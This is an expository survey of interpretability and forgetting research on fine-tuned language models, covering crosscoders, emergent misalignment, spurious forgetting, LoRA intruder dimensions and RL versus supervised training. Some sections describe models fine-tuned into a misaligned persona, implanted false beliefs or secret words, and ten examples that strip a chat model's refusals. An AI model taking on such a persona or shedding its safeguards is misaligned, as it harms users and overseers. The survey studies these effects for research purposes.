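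If the same feature now responds to different inputs, something earlier in the network must have changed. Reuse can therefore require new connections, or at least different strengths for old ones. Circuit studies examine these connections. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning re-weights components, and by Prakash and colleagues, who found that it strengthens existing circuits. Minder and colleagues caution that much research of this kind has covered a single circuit or a toy model, so it may not describe the fine-tuning that large models usually undergo.

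### Four small fine-tuning runs on Gemma 3

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argues that a model's features can change greatly even when its hidden states remain stable. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on judging entailment (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling run used only 50 training examples, while the others used 2,000 each. Chopra calls the starting point the base model, but both it and the feature dictionaries came from the instruction-tuned version, so the study measures further training of an existing assistant.

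Chopra compared the model's hidden states and feature activations before and after training. The table gives the average cosine similarity for each at an early and a late layer of the 26-layer network.

| Training | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
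| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The features changed much more than the hidden states, especially in the late layer. Much of this change happened early in training. In the entailment run, feature similarity at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after the first 400 examples.

The two measures can differ because hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so their cosine can stay high even when smaller components change. For example, the cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 0.99. A dictionary that accounts for the constant 10 separately would show one feature switching off and another switching on, giving a cosine of 0. Chopra's result is a good reason not to treat a cosine of 0.96 as proof that little has changed. But he doesn't report how far the feature activations would move after a random change of the same size, so it's hard to say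 how much of the drift is meaningful.

Chopra also subtracted the hidden states before fine-tuning from those after it and looked for the main directions of change. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variance in the changes, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 17 to 33 percent. Fine-tuning seems to have shifted the early layer mostly in one direction, while its effects on the late layer were more varied.

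To interpret these directions, Chopra pushed the original hidden states along them and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features' descriptions into categories. After training on either mathematics or entailment, features for computer code were the largest category in the late layer, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but the samples are tiny. Code features made up 40 percent of the sample after entailment training, which is four features out of ten.

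Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, affected the early layer more than the late one. He bases this on the 30 features it flipped at layer 7 and the 10 at layer 22. But he kept only the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusually disruptive direction, and he found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The totals therefore depend on the number of directions, not on how many features flipped overall. In the table of similarities, refusal training changed the late layer more, as the other tasks did.

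### Crosscoders and false discoveries

A dictionary learned before fine-tuning can't contain a feature that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder avoids this limit by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ for a given input, but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's hidden state:

$$h^{\text{base}}\approx b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}\approx b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

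If a feature is useful only in the assistant, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with the decoder-norm ratio, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The ratio is 0.5 when the assistant's direction and the base model's direction have equal lengths. If the assistant's direction has length 1 and the base model's has length 0.05, the ratio is 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if the ratio is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

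When they trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its assistant, it labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. About two-thirds of these turned out to be present in the base model as well. Minder and colleagues trace the errors to the standard sparsity penalty, which adds the following cost to the training objective:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

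This penalty can remove short directions because it grows with length. In a simplified version with one feature, suppose the correct direction for the base model has length $a$, and the crosscoder learns the length $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12(a-x)^2+\mu x$. The best length is $a-\mu$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.3$, a direction that should have length 1 gets length 0.7, while one that should have length 0.2 disappears. A feature that fine-tuning only strengthened can therefore look new, because its direction in the base model was set to zero.

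The penalty also doesn't favour one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together add the same amount and rebuild the hidden states equally well. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In most of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes use the same direction for different inputs.

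To detect false discoveries, they measured how well a feature's chat direction explained each model's hidden states whenever the feature was active. Let $\beta$ be the multiple of the feature that fits best. The test is the ratio

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

which is near 0 for a feature specific to the assistant and near 1 for a shared one. If a concept is always present in the assistant when the feature is active, and present at the same strength in the base model 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.6. Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only label as false if the ratio was above that.

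BatchTopK replaces the standard penalty with a limit on the average number of active features, and it doesn't penalise vector length. Two duplicate features count twice towards this limit, so training favours merging them into one shared feature. The table compares the two methods on five pairs of models. Each of the last two pairs consists of an already fine-tuned model and a version of it that had further training.

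| Models compared | Standard penalty: new features | False | BatchTopK: new features | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

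With the better method, only a tiny fraction of the features were new. But the counts of zero depend partly on the cut-off, and the medical model still had 13 features that were mostly specific to it under the stricter version of the other test.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards features that both models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is worth 1.2 in total, so it beats a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK may therefore leave out some real chat-only features. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by giving each model its own budget, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but more of them were false.

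### What the chat-specific features do

The features that survived these checks mostly concern the role of an assistant. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another is active on stereotypes about groups of people but not on a question about building a bomb. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own experiences, leaves out necessary information or specifies the length of the answer. About 40 percent are active mainly on the markers that a chat template puts around each message.

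Minder and colleagues tested whether such features affect the assistant's behaviour by adding them to the base model's hidden states and passing the result through the assistant's remaining layers. They used the 3,176 features with the highest decoder-norm ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Near the start of an answer, adding the half with higher ratios closed 50 percent of the gap between these hybrid outputs and the assistant's own, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. So features that are more specific to the assistant also account for more of its behaviour.

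The dictionary missed a lot, however. Using all its features closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of an answer, but only 59 percent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the assistant's hidden state that the crosscoder failed to rebuild was at least as useful as the part it rebuilt. The new features in the dictionary therefore don't include everything new in the model.

Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active on different inputs, because they compute $\nu$ only on inputs where the feature is active. Suppose the base model has a feature for false statements that is active when characters in novels lie, and fine-tuning makes it active on users' mistakes. On those mistakes, the base model's hidden states would not contain the feature, so $\nu$ would be near zero and the feature would count as specific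 to the assistant.

Some evidence suggests that not every chat-only feature is an old direction used in a new context. If they all were, we might expect their directions to match other features in the dictionary, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a shared or base-only feature. The chat-only features could still be combinations of several old features, but they aren't simple duplicates.

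### Looking for small changes

Even an improved crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which may change a behaviour completely while barely altering the hidden states. Such small changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so common shared features take nearly all the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by reserving 80 percent of the dictionary for features that are not shared. They also add a second objective:

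$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\lVert\left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{start}}\right)-\left(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{start}}\right)z\right\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ contains the activations of the reserved features, and each $W$ contains their directions in one model. This rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the models, however small it is. Part of the training text is the two models' own answers to ordinary prompts, which makes the differences easier to detect.

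Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known changes, such as false beliefs, a secret word or a preference for cats. In each model, they examined the three features with the most lopsided decoder norms. In all ten, steering with at least one of these features affected the trained behaviour. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features produced such a feature for only four. As a check, they applied the new method to two identical copies of a Llama assistant. All the decoder-norm ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show differences where there were none.

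Kassem and colleagues then steered the starting models, which had never had the narrow training. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its starting model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when they added the direction they had found. They describe such a direction as a latent capability of the starting model, which goes too far for a made-up fact. The result shows that the starting model's later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model ever produced it on its own.

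By contrast, steering the starting model with the direction for the cat preference made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but didn't create a clear preference for cats. Perhaps fine-tuning connected an existing feature for animals to something more specific that this one direction didn't represent.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics too. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a good test of whether fine-tuning reuses features. Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice also starts recommending reckless investments. Training could have caused this by strengthening an existing feature for malicious or irresponsible characters, since that feature would already influence many topics. A new feature just for giving bad medical advice would be unlikely to affect what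 the model says about investments.

OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports the second explanation. The researchers trained a dictionary of about 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using pre-training text, and applied it to post-trained versions. Kassem and colleagues report that the OpenAI researchers compared feature activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning and searched among the roughly 1,000 features that differed most. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary, "misaligned persona" features exist in the base model and become stronger during fine-tuning on harmful content.

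The choice of dictionary partly determines that finding. The dictionary came from the base model, so any feature the search found must have existed before fine-tuning. The search could still have failed to find an old feature capable of controlling the new behaviour, but it found at least one. The study is therefore good evidence that existing features are involved in the new behaviour, but much weaker evidence that no new features are.

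Kassem and colleagues provide an independent check, since their method learns from both models and favours features that differ between them. They studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recklessness in extreme sports. In each case, one feature largely controlled the misaligned behaviour. Adding its direction to the starting model produced misaligned answers it didn't otherwise give. The inputs that activated the feature most included exploitative role-play and cryptocurrency speculation, so the feature seems to represent a general type of character more than a medical or sporting topic.

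Adding the direction to the starting model increased misalignment more than subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced it. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature amplifies harmful answers but doesn't control them equally in both directions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may also have created other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. A second feature controlled refusal, so the training affected more than one mechanism.

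At least the Llama model in these experiments was already an assistant before fine-tuning, so the misalignment direction could have come from pre-training or from earlier post-training. OpenAI's base-model dictionary is stronger evidence about where the direction came from, while Kassem and colleagues' experiments are less vulnerable to the bias towards old features. Together they make reuse the most likely explanation for most of the effect.

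### Re-weighting or construction?

The tools have different biases. A base model's dictionary can represent changes only in terms of old features, and anything else ends up in the reconstruction error. A standard crosscoder exaggerates the number of new features. BatchTopK favours shared features, and Delta-Crosscoder favours differences. Studies with opposite biases still agree that most features are shared and that behaviour can change a great deal through a small number of features, which strengthens the evidence for both findings.

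They disagree more about the remainder, partly over what counts as a feature. Lieberum and colleagues note that larger dictionaries may learn frequent combinations of existing features as separate features. If an assistant regularly combines "harmful request" with "inability to help", a small dictionary might represent the result as two old features, while a large dictionary for the same model might represent it as a single new feature for refusal.

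A better test would be to learn a dictionary of features from the fine-tuned model alone, then look for each feature's direction in the base model across many kinds of text, including text that doesn't activate the feature in the fine-tuned model. A feature with no match in the base model, even as a combination of a few old features, would be a strong candidate for a new one. Researchers would also need to show that removing it changes the fine-tuned model's behaviour, and repeat the comparison with a second dictionary trained from a different random seed.

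So far, the evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mainly re-weights and reuses existing features, though it also builds some new ones related to the assistant's role. In Galichin and colleagues' comparison of six model families and sizes, the new features account for a few percent of the variance. That share is small, but the refusal and misalignment experiments show that a few features can determine whether a model is safe, so even rare new features can matter.

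## When does fine-tuning destroy what was there?

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The term describes a drop in performance, which can have two causes. The model may have stopped using information that its hidden states still contain, or the hidden states may have lost that information. In language models, many of the largest drops are of the first kind, and a little retraining reverses them. Fine-tuning can also remove information, though the clearest demonstrations come from image networks and older models such as RoBERTa.

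### Losing the task but keeping the facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using a model trained only on facts they controlled. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and pre-trained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of them. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about those same people, and then to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the second fine-tuning, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

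To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the answers to the test questions, and knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The retrained model answered nearly every test question correctly when retraining began after those 150 steps, and 96 percent when it began at the end of the second fine-tuning. At most a few percent of the facts had therefore disappeared. The comparison is conservative, because the score before retraining required only the first token of the answer to be correct, while the score afterwards required the whole answer.

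The weights changed in a way that fits this account. During the first 150 steps, they moved along nearly the same directions as during the original question-answering training, as if undoing it. Later steps moved them in directions almost perpendicular to these, especially in the bottom layers and the token embeddings. Freezing some of the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, and mixing in 20 percent of the old data raised it to 77 percent. Subtracting a task vector for the early part of the second fine-tuning raised it to only 23 percent when accuracy on the new task had to stay above 99 percent.

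Zheng and colleagues summarise their view as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where alignment means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The plus sign is misleading, since a model with no alignment fails however much it knows. Their argument from hidden states is weaker than the retraining result. They found that the hidden states' main direction of variation hardly shifted during the second fine-tuning, and suggest that the old content is therefore still there. But directions with little variance can hold important information, so some of the old content could have been lost even though the main direction was stable.

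They found similar reversals in existing assistants. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals restored the rate to about 99 percent, but the test set contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and rebounded while it was learning a different one, which would be hard to explain if the skill had been lost.

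A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), proposes that this kind of alignment is fragile because it governs only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a few examples could turn refusals off or on by changing how answers begin. The proposed remedy is training that keeps the alignment in place over roughly the first 10 to 20 tokens.

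### Recovering a skill by changing the prompt

Retraining alters the weights, so a cleaner test is to change only the prompt. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, give an example of why this might work. They asked a model whether one sentence followed from another, and it replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a topic-sorting task it had since learned. It seems to have mistaken one task for the other. Sun and colleagues credit Kotha and colleagues with the general hypothesis that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newest abilities without removing the older ones. Kotha and colleagues had tested it on synthetic data and small transformers.

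Sun and colleagues first supplied the opening words of a correct explanation and let the model continue. On MNLI, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 returned to its earlier accuracy when given 40 percent of the explanation, while a half-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 80 percent. These figures overstate how much the models retained, because text beyond the first 20 percent of an explanation starts to give the answer away. At 20 percent, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models recovered only part of their earlier accuracy.

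For each task, they then took 100 examples that the model used to get right and now got wrong. They searched automatically for strings of meaningless text that would make the model answer correctly when added to the prompt. The strings restored the correct answer in more than 90 percent of the examples.

Sun and colleagues call this direct evidence that the ability was still there, but their search method makes that doubtful. They searched for a separate string for every example, targeting either the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation. MNLI has only three possible answers, and a search that can adjust many tokens might make a model give any of them. It would help to run the same search for wrong answers, and to run it on a model that had never learned the task. A single string that worked on many unseen examples would be even better evidence.

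The invented biographies avoid this problem because nothing in the retraining could supply the missing facts. With a general skill such as judging sentiment, retraining on fresh examples might simply teach the skill again, so the model should be compared with one that never had the skill and gets the same retraining. Even a convincing recovery doesn't show that the hidden states kept their old layout, since a model could regain its accuracy with its representations rotated or their neighbours reordered. Failure to recover is also inconclusive, because a better prompt or longer retraining might succeed.

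### Feature distortion in image models

The best-understood form of damage occurs when developers add a new output layer, or head, to a pre-trained network and train both together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues worked out the mechanism for simple linear networks and tested its predictions on image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

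In a made-up example, pre-training has combined two inputs into a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $b_1=b_2=1$. A new head multiplies this feature by $v$. The correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, so the feature needs no change and the head only has to reach $v=2$. However, $x_2$ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

1. The head starts at $v=0$, so the predictions are wrong even though the feature is right.
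2. Training can correct them by raising $v$ or by raising $b_1$, and it does both.
3. It leaves $b_2$ at 1, because $b_2$ has no effect on any training example.
4. Training stops when $v\,b_1=2$. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, which gives $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$.

The model now computes $2x_1+1.25x_2$. It is perfect on the training data and wrong wherever $x_2$ matters. The same thing happens with many features. If $X$ holds the training inputs, $Y$ the correct outputs, $B$ the feature weights and $v$ the head, the gradient for the features is

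$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is absent from the training inputs, then $Xu=0$ and fine-tuning doesn't update the features for $u$. The head then adapts to features that have changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. A low learning rate doesn't prevent this, because the derivation assumes infinitely small steps.

Training the head first helps because, with the feature frozen, $v$ reaches 2, which leaves no error for later full fine-tuning to correct. Kumar and colleagues compared the three approaches on image classification, testing each on images like those in training and on ten sets that differed from them, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

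| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train everything together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head alone beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar image sets. The two exceptions were designed to closely match the training data. Stopping fine-tuning at the point that gave the best results on the unfamiliar images closed only part of the gap.

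Measurements of the features support the theory less firmly. The linear theory predicts no movement in directions the training data lack, but in one dataset fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones, by an average of 0.0167 compared with 0.0188. Training the head first cut both figures to about 0.001, which is better evidence that the untrained head causes most of the disturbance.

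Feature distortion also differs from erasure. The accuracy figures show that a head fitted to one group of images fails on another, but a new head trained on the second group might still do well. Among language models, the mechanism should apply most directly to BERT-style classifiers, which are given an untrained head. An assistant normally keeps the base model's output matrix, so the main source of the distortion is missing.

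Recent theory suggests that a network can learn something new without distorting what it has already learned. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a small network that already has all but one of the features it needs. If the head learns much faster than the layer below, the network learns the missing feature and keeps the old ones intact. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular to one another and applies only to two-layer networks.

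### Representational collapse and unlearning

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) looked for damage from fine-tuning in a language model. They use the term "representational collapse" for the way fine-tuning narrows the wide range of information in a pre-trained model to what the current task needs.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment, froze it and trained a linear layer for each of six other language tasks. They did the same with versions fine-tuned by their own method, which adds a little random noise to the input's vectors and penalises the model if its predictions change. The representations from ordinary fine-tuning did worse than those from the new method on all six tasks, which shows that they were less reusable. Because the experiment compares fine-tuning methods with each other, it can't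 show how much either lost relative to the base model.

In a second experiment, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model on sentiment and then on three more tasks in turn, training a new sentiment probe at each stage. The probe's score fell with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their method. Because each probe was newly trained, the fall points to a real loss at the layer it reads. However, that layer is at the top of the network, where RoBERTa's losses are usually heaviest. Some of what was lost also came from the first fine-tuning rather than from pre-training.

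The practical harm from representation collapse seems to have been modest. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected that staying close to the original representations would matter most for a multilingual model fine-tuned only in English, but the better variant of their method raised average accuracy across 15 languages only from 80.9 to 81.4 percent. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) takes a more direct approach, penalising changes from the pre-trained representations during fine-tuning, and also reports less collapse. It cites evidence that resetting the top layers before fine-tuning can improve results, so preserving those layers may not be desirable.

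In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer studied networks whose early layers are mostly convolutional, a design used mainly for images, and concluded that fine-tuning unlearns pre-trained structure that the new task can't use. But in at least one case, BERT kept information about who did what to whom after training on an entailment task that had little use for it. The results may differ because of the networks, the tasks or the measures, since the first study used similarity scores and the second used probes.

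### Intruder directions in low-rank adapters

Any weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and each pair has a strength. Fine-tuning all the weights mostly leaves the strongest directions nearly unchanged. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that low-rank adapters often add strong directions that resemble none of the original ones, and calls these new directions intruder dimensions.

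The old directions together span the whole space, so an intruder must be a combination of them. An adapter can still create a strong new direction by mixing so many old ones that the result resembles no single one. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 old directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, with each.

Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, which the study measured as a rise in loss on text like their pre-training data. The link appears to be causal, because scaling the intruders down after training reduced forgetting without harming performance on the new task. Since this simple edit to the weights reversed much of the forgetting, the information had been disturbed rather than removed.

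Adapters still forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, even when both fitted the new task equally well. But at high learning rates, adapters acquired many intruders and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

The training signal matters as well as the choice of weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained an assistant model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They trained some versions by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Across dozens of models with different settings, they compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

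With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved on the new task. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply after mathematics training, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in the old scores. The supervised examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for science from GPT-4o, so the model was learning to imitate other models' answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it learned from its own attempts.

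Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this difference explains the result. They measured how far a fine-tuned model $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so it might cut C to 0.01 and leave A three times as likely as B. The divergence is then about 0.43. If the supervised examples all happen to use B, training might give B a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Both models are right 99 percent of the time, but the second has a divergence of about 2.74, largely because training also cut the probability of A, an acceptable answer.

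Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image network to test many explanations of forgetting with little compute. The network had to label handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each quantity explained.

| Measured change | Variation explained |
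|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 96% |
| The same with the two models swapped | 93% |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Size of the change in activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent, which is still high and is the relevant figure for such models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96 percent as a finding across several kinds of training, without separating the digit network from the language models.

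Two interventions in the digit network provide causal evidence. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The choice of target answers therefore matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues also dispute Lai and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning forgets less because it uses wrong answers as negative examples. On the science task, a method that trained on the model's own answers but ignored the wrong ones forgot as little as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

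Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's representations much more than reinforcement learning did, though both models did about equally well on the new task. On Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, measured with a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary supervised training can reorder neighbours in a modern language model, even on unrelated text. It fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning moved the directions behind repetition and sycophancy, while reinforcement learning mostly kept them in place.

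Shenfeld and colleagues go further and suggest that these shifts show up as forgetting. This calls for caution, because their own table shows that changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly in the digit network. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows why moving further on the new task disrupts old knowledge. They also did not train probes on the two models, so the low similarity score does not establish whether any distinction was erased.

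### Are sparse updates the reason?

One candidate explanation is that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

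The few weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers and matrices, and the changes had almost the highest possible rank, unlike those made by a low-rank adapter. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only these weights and froze the rest, they got nearly the same model. They suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities because it updates so few weights.

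Shenfeld and colleagues trace the sparsity to rounding. Most models are trained in the bfloat16 number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. Repeating the training in a more precise format gave models that performed identically, with no sparsity in their updates. This explanation is partly compatible with that of Mukherjee and colleagues, who think the main cause is training on answers close to the model's own. That would make updates small, and rounding would then erase the smallest.

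But sparsity probably doesn't protect old abilities. Removing it made no difference to performance in the more precise format. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted as reinforcement learning several methods that learn from fixed pairs of good and bad answers. One of them, SimPO, left 86.5 percent of a Llama model's weights unchanged, yet it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning in the science experiment. The two studies used different models and data, so this comparison isn't a direct test. The density of supervised updates can also be misleading, because DARE could discard 90 percent of them with little effect.

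### Which conditions predict damage?

Distance from the model's own answers is the predictor of forgetting with the best experimental support in language models. KL divergence, a measure of this distance, is useful in practice because developers can calculate it during fine-tuning from the new data alone, without testing every old ability. But it measures the effect of training, so they can't calculate it from a dataset in advance. It is reasonable to infer from the same experiments that training on another model's answers is riskier than training on the model's own, but the amount of risk will depend on how different the two models are.

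The evidence on learning rate also comes from experiments. High rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting in adapters, and made fine-tuned models harder to merge. A low rate helps less when the head is new, for the reason shown in the toy example.

The duration of fine-tuning affects performance and knowledge differently. With the invented biographies, most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while the stored facts eroded slowly over the rest of the training. Long training might explain the heavy losses in the upper layers of RoBERTa and XLNet, but this remains a conjecture because the longer runs also used different tasks.

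Training RoBERTa on several tasks in sequence made its representations less useful for the first task. In the biography experiment, replaying old data reduced forgetting. Each round of fine-tuning may also leave a model more fragile in the next, but this is a conjecture. The loss of redundant copies in XLNet makes it plausible, but none of these studies tested it by fine-tuning such a model again. The evidence that tasks sharing components interfere with each other is weaker, because the experiment that froze shared components had no control.

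The effect of model size on forgetting is the least settled. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger models forget less, but their own results did not support this. When they repeated supervised fine-tuning on science questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities but lost just as much of that ability for the same gain on the new task. None of these experiments covers models as large as today's leading assistants.
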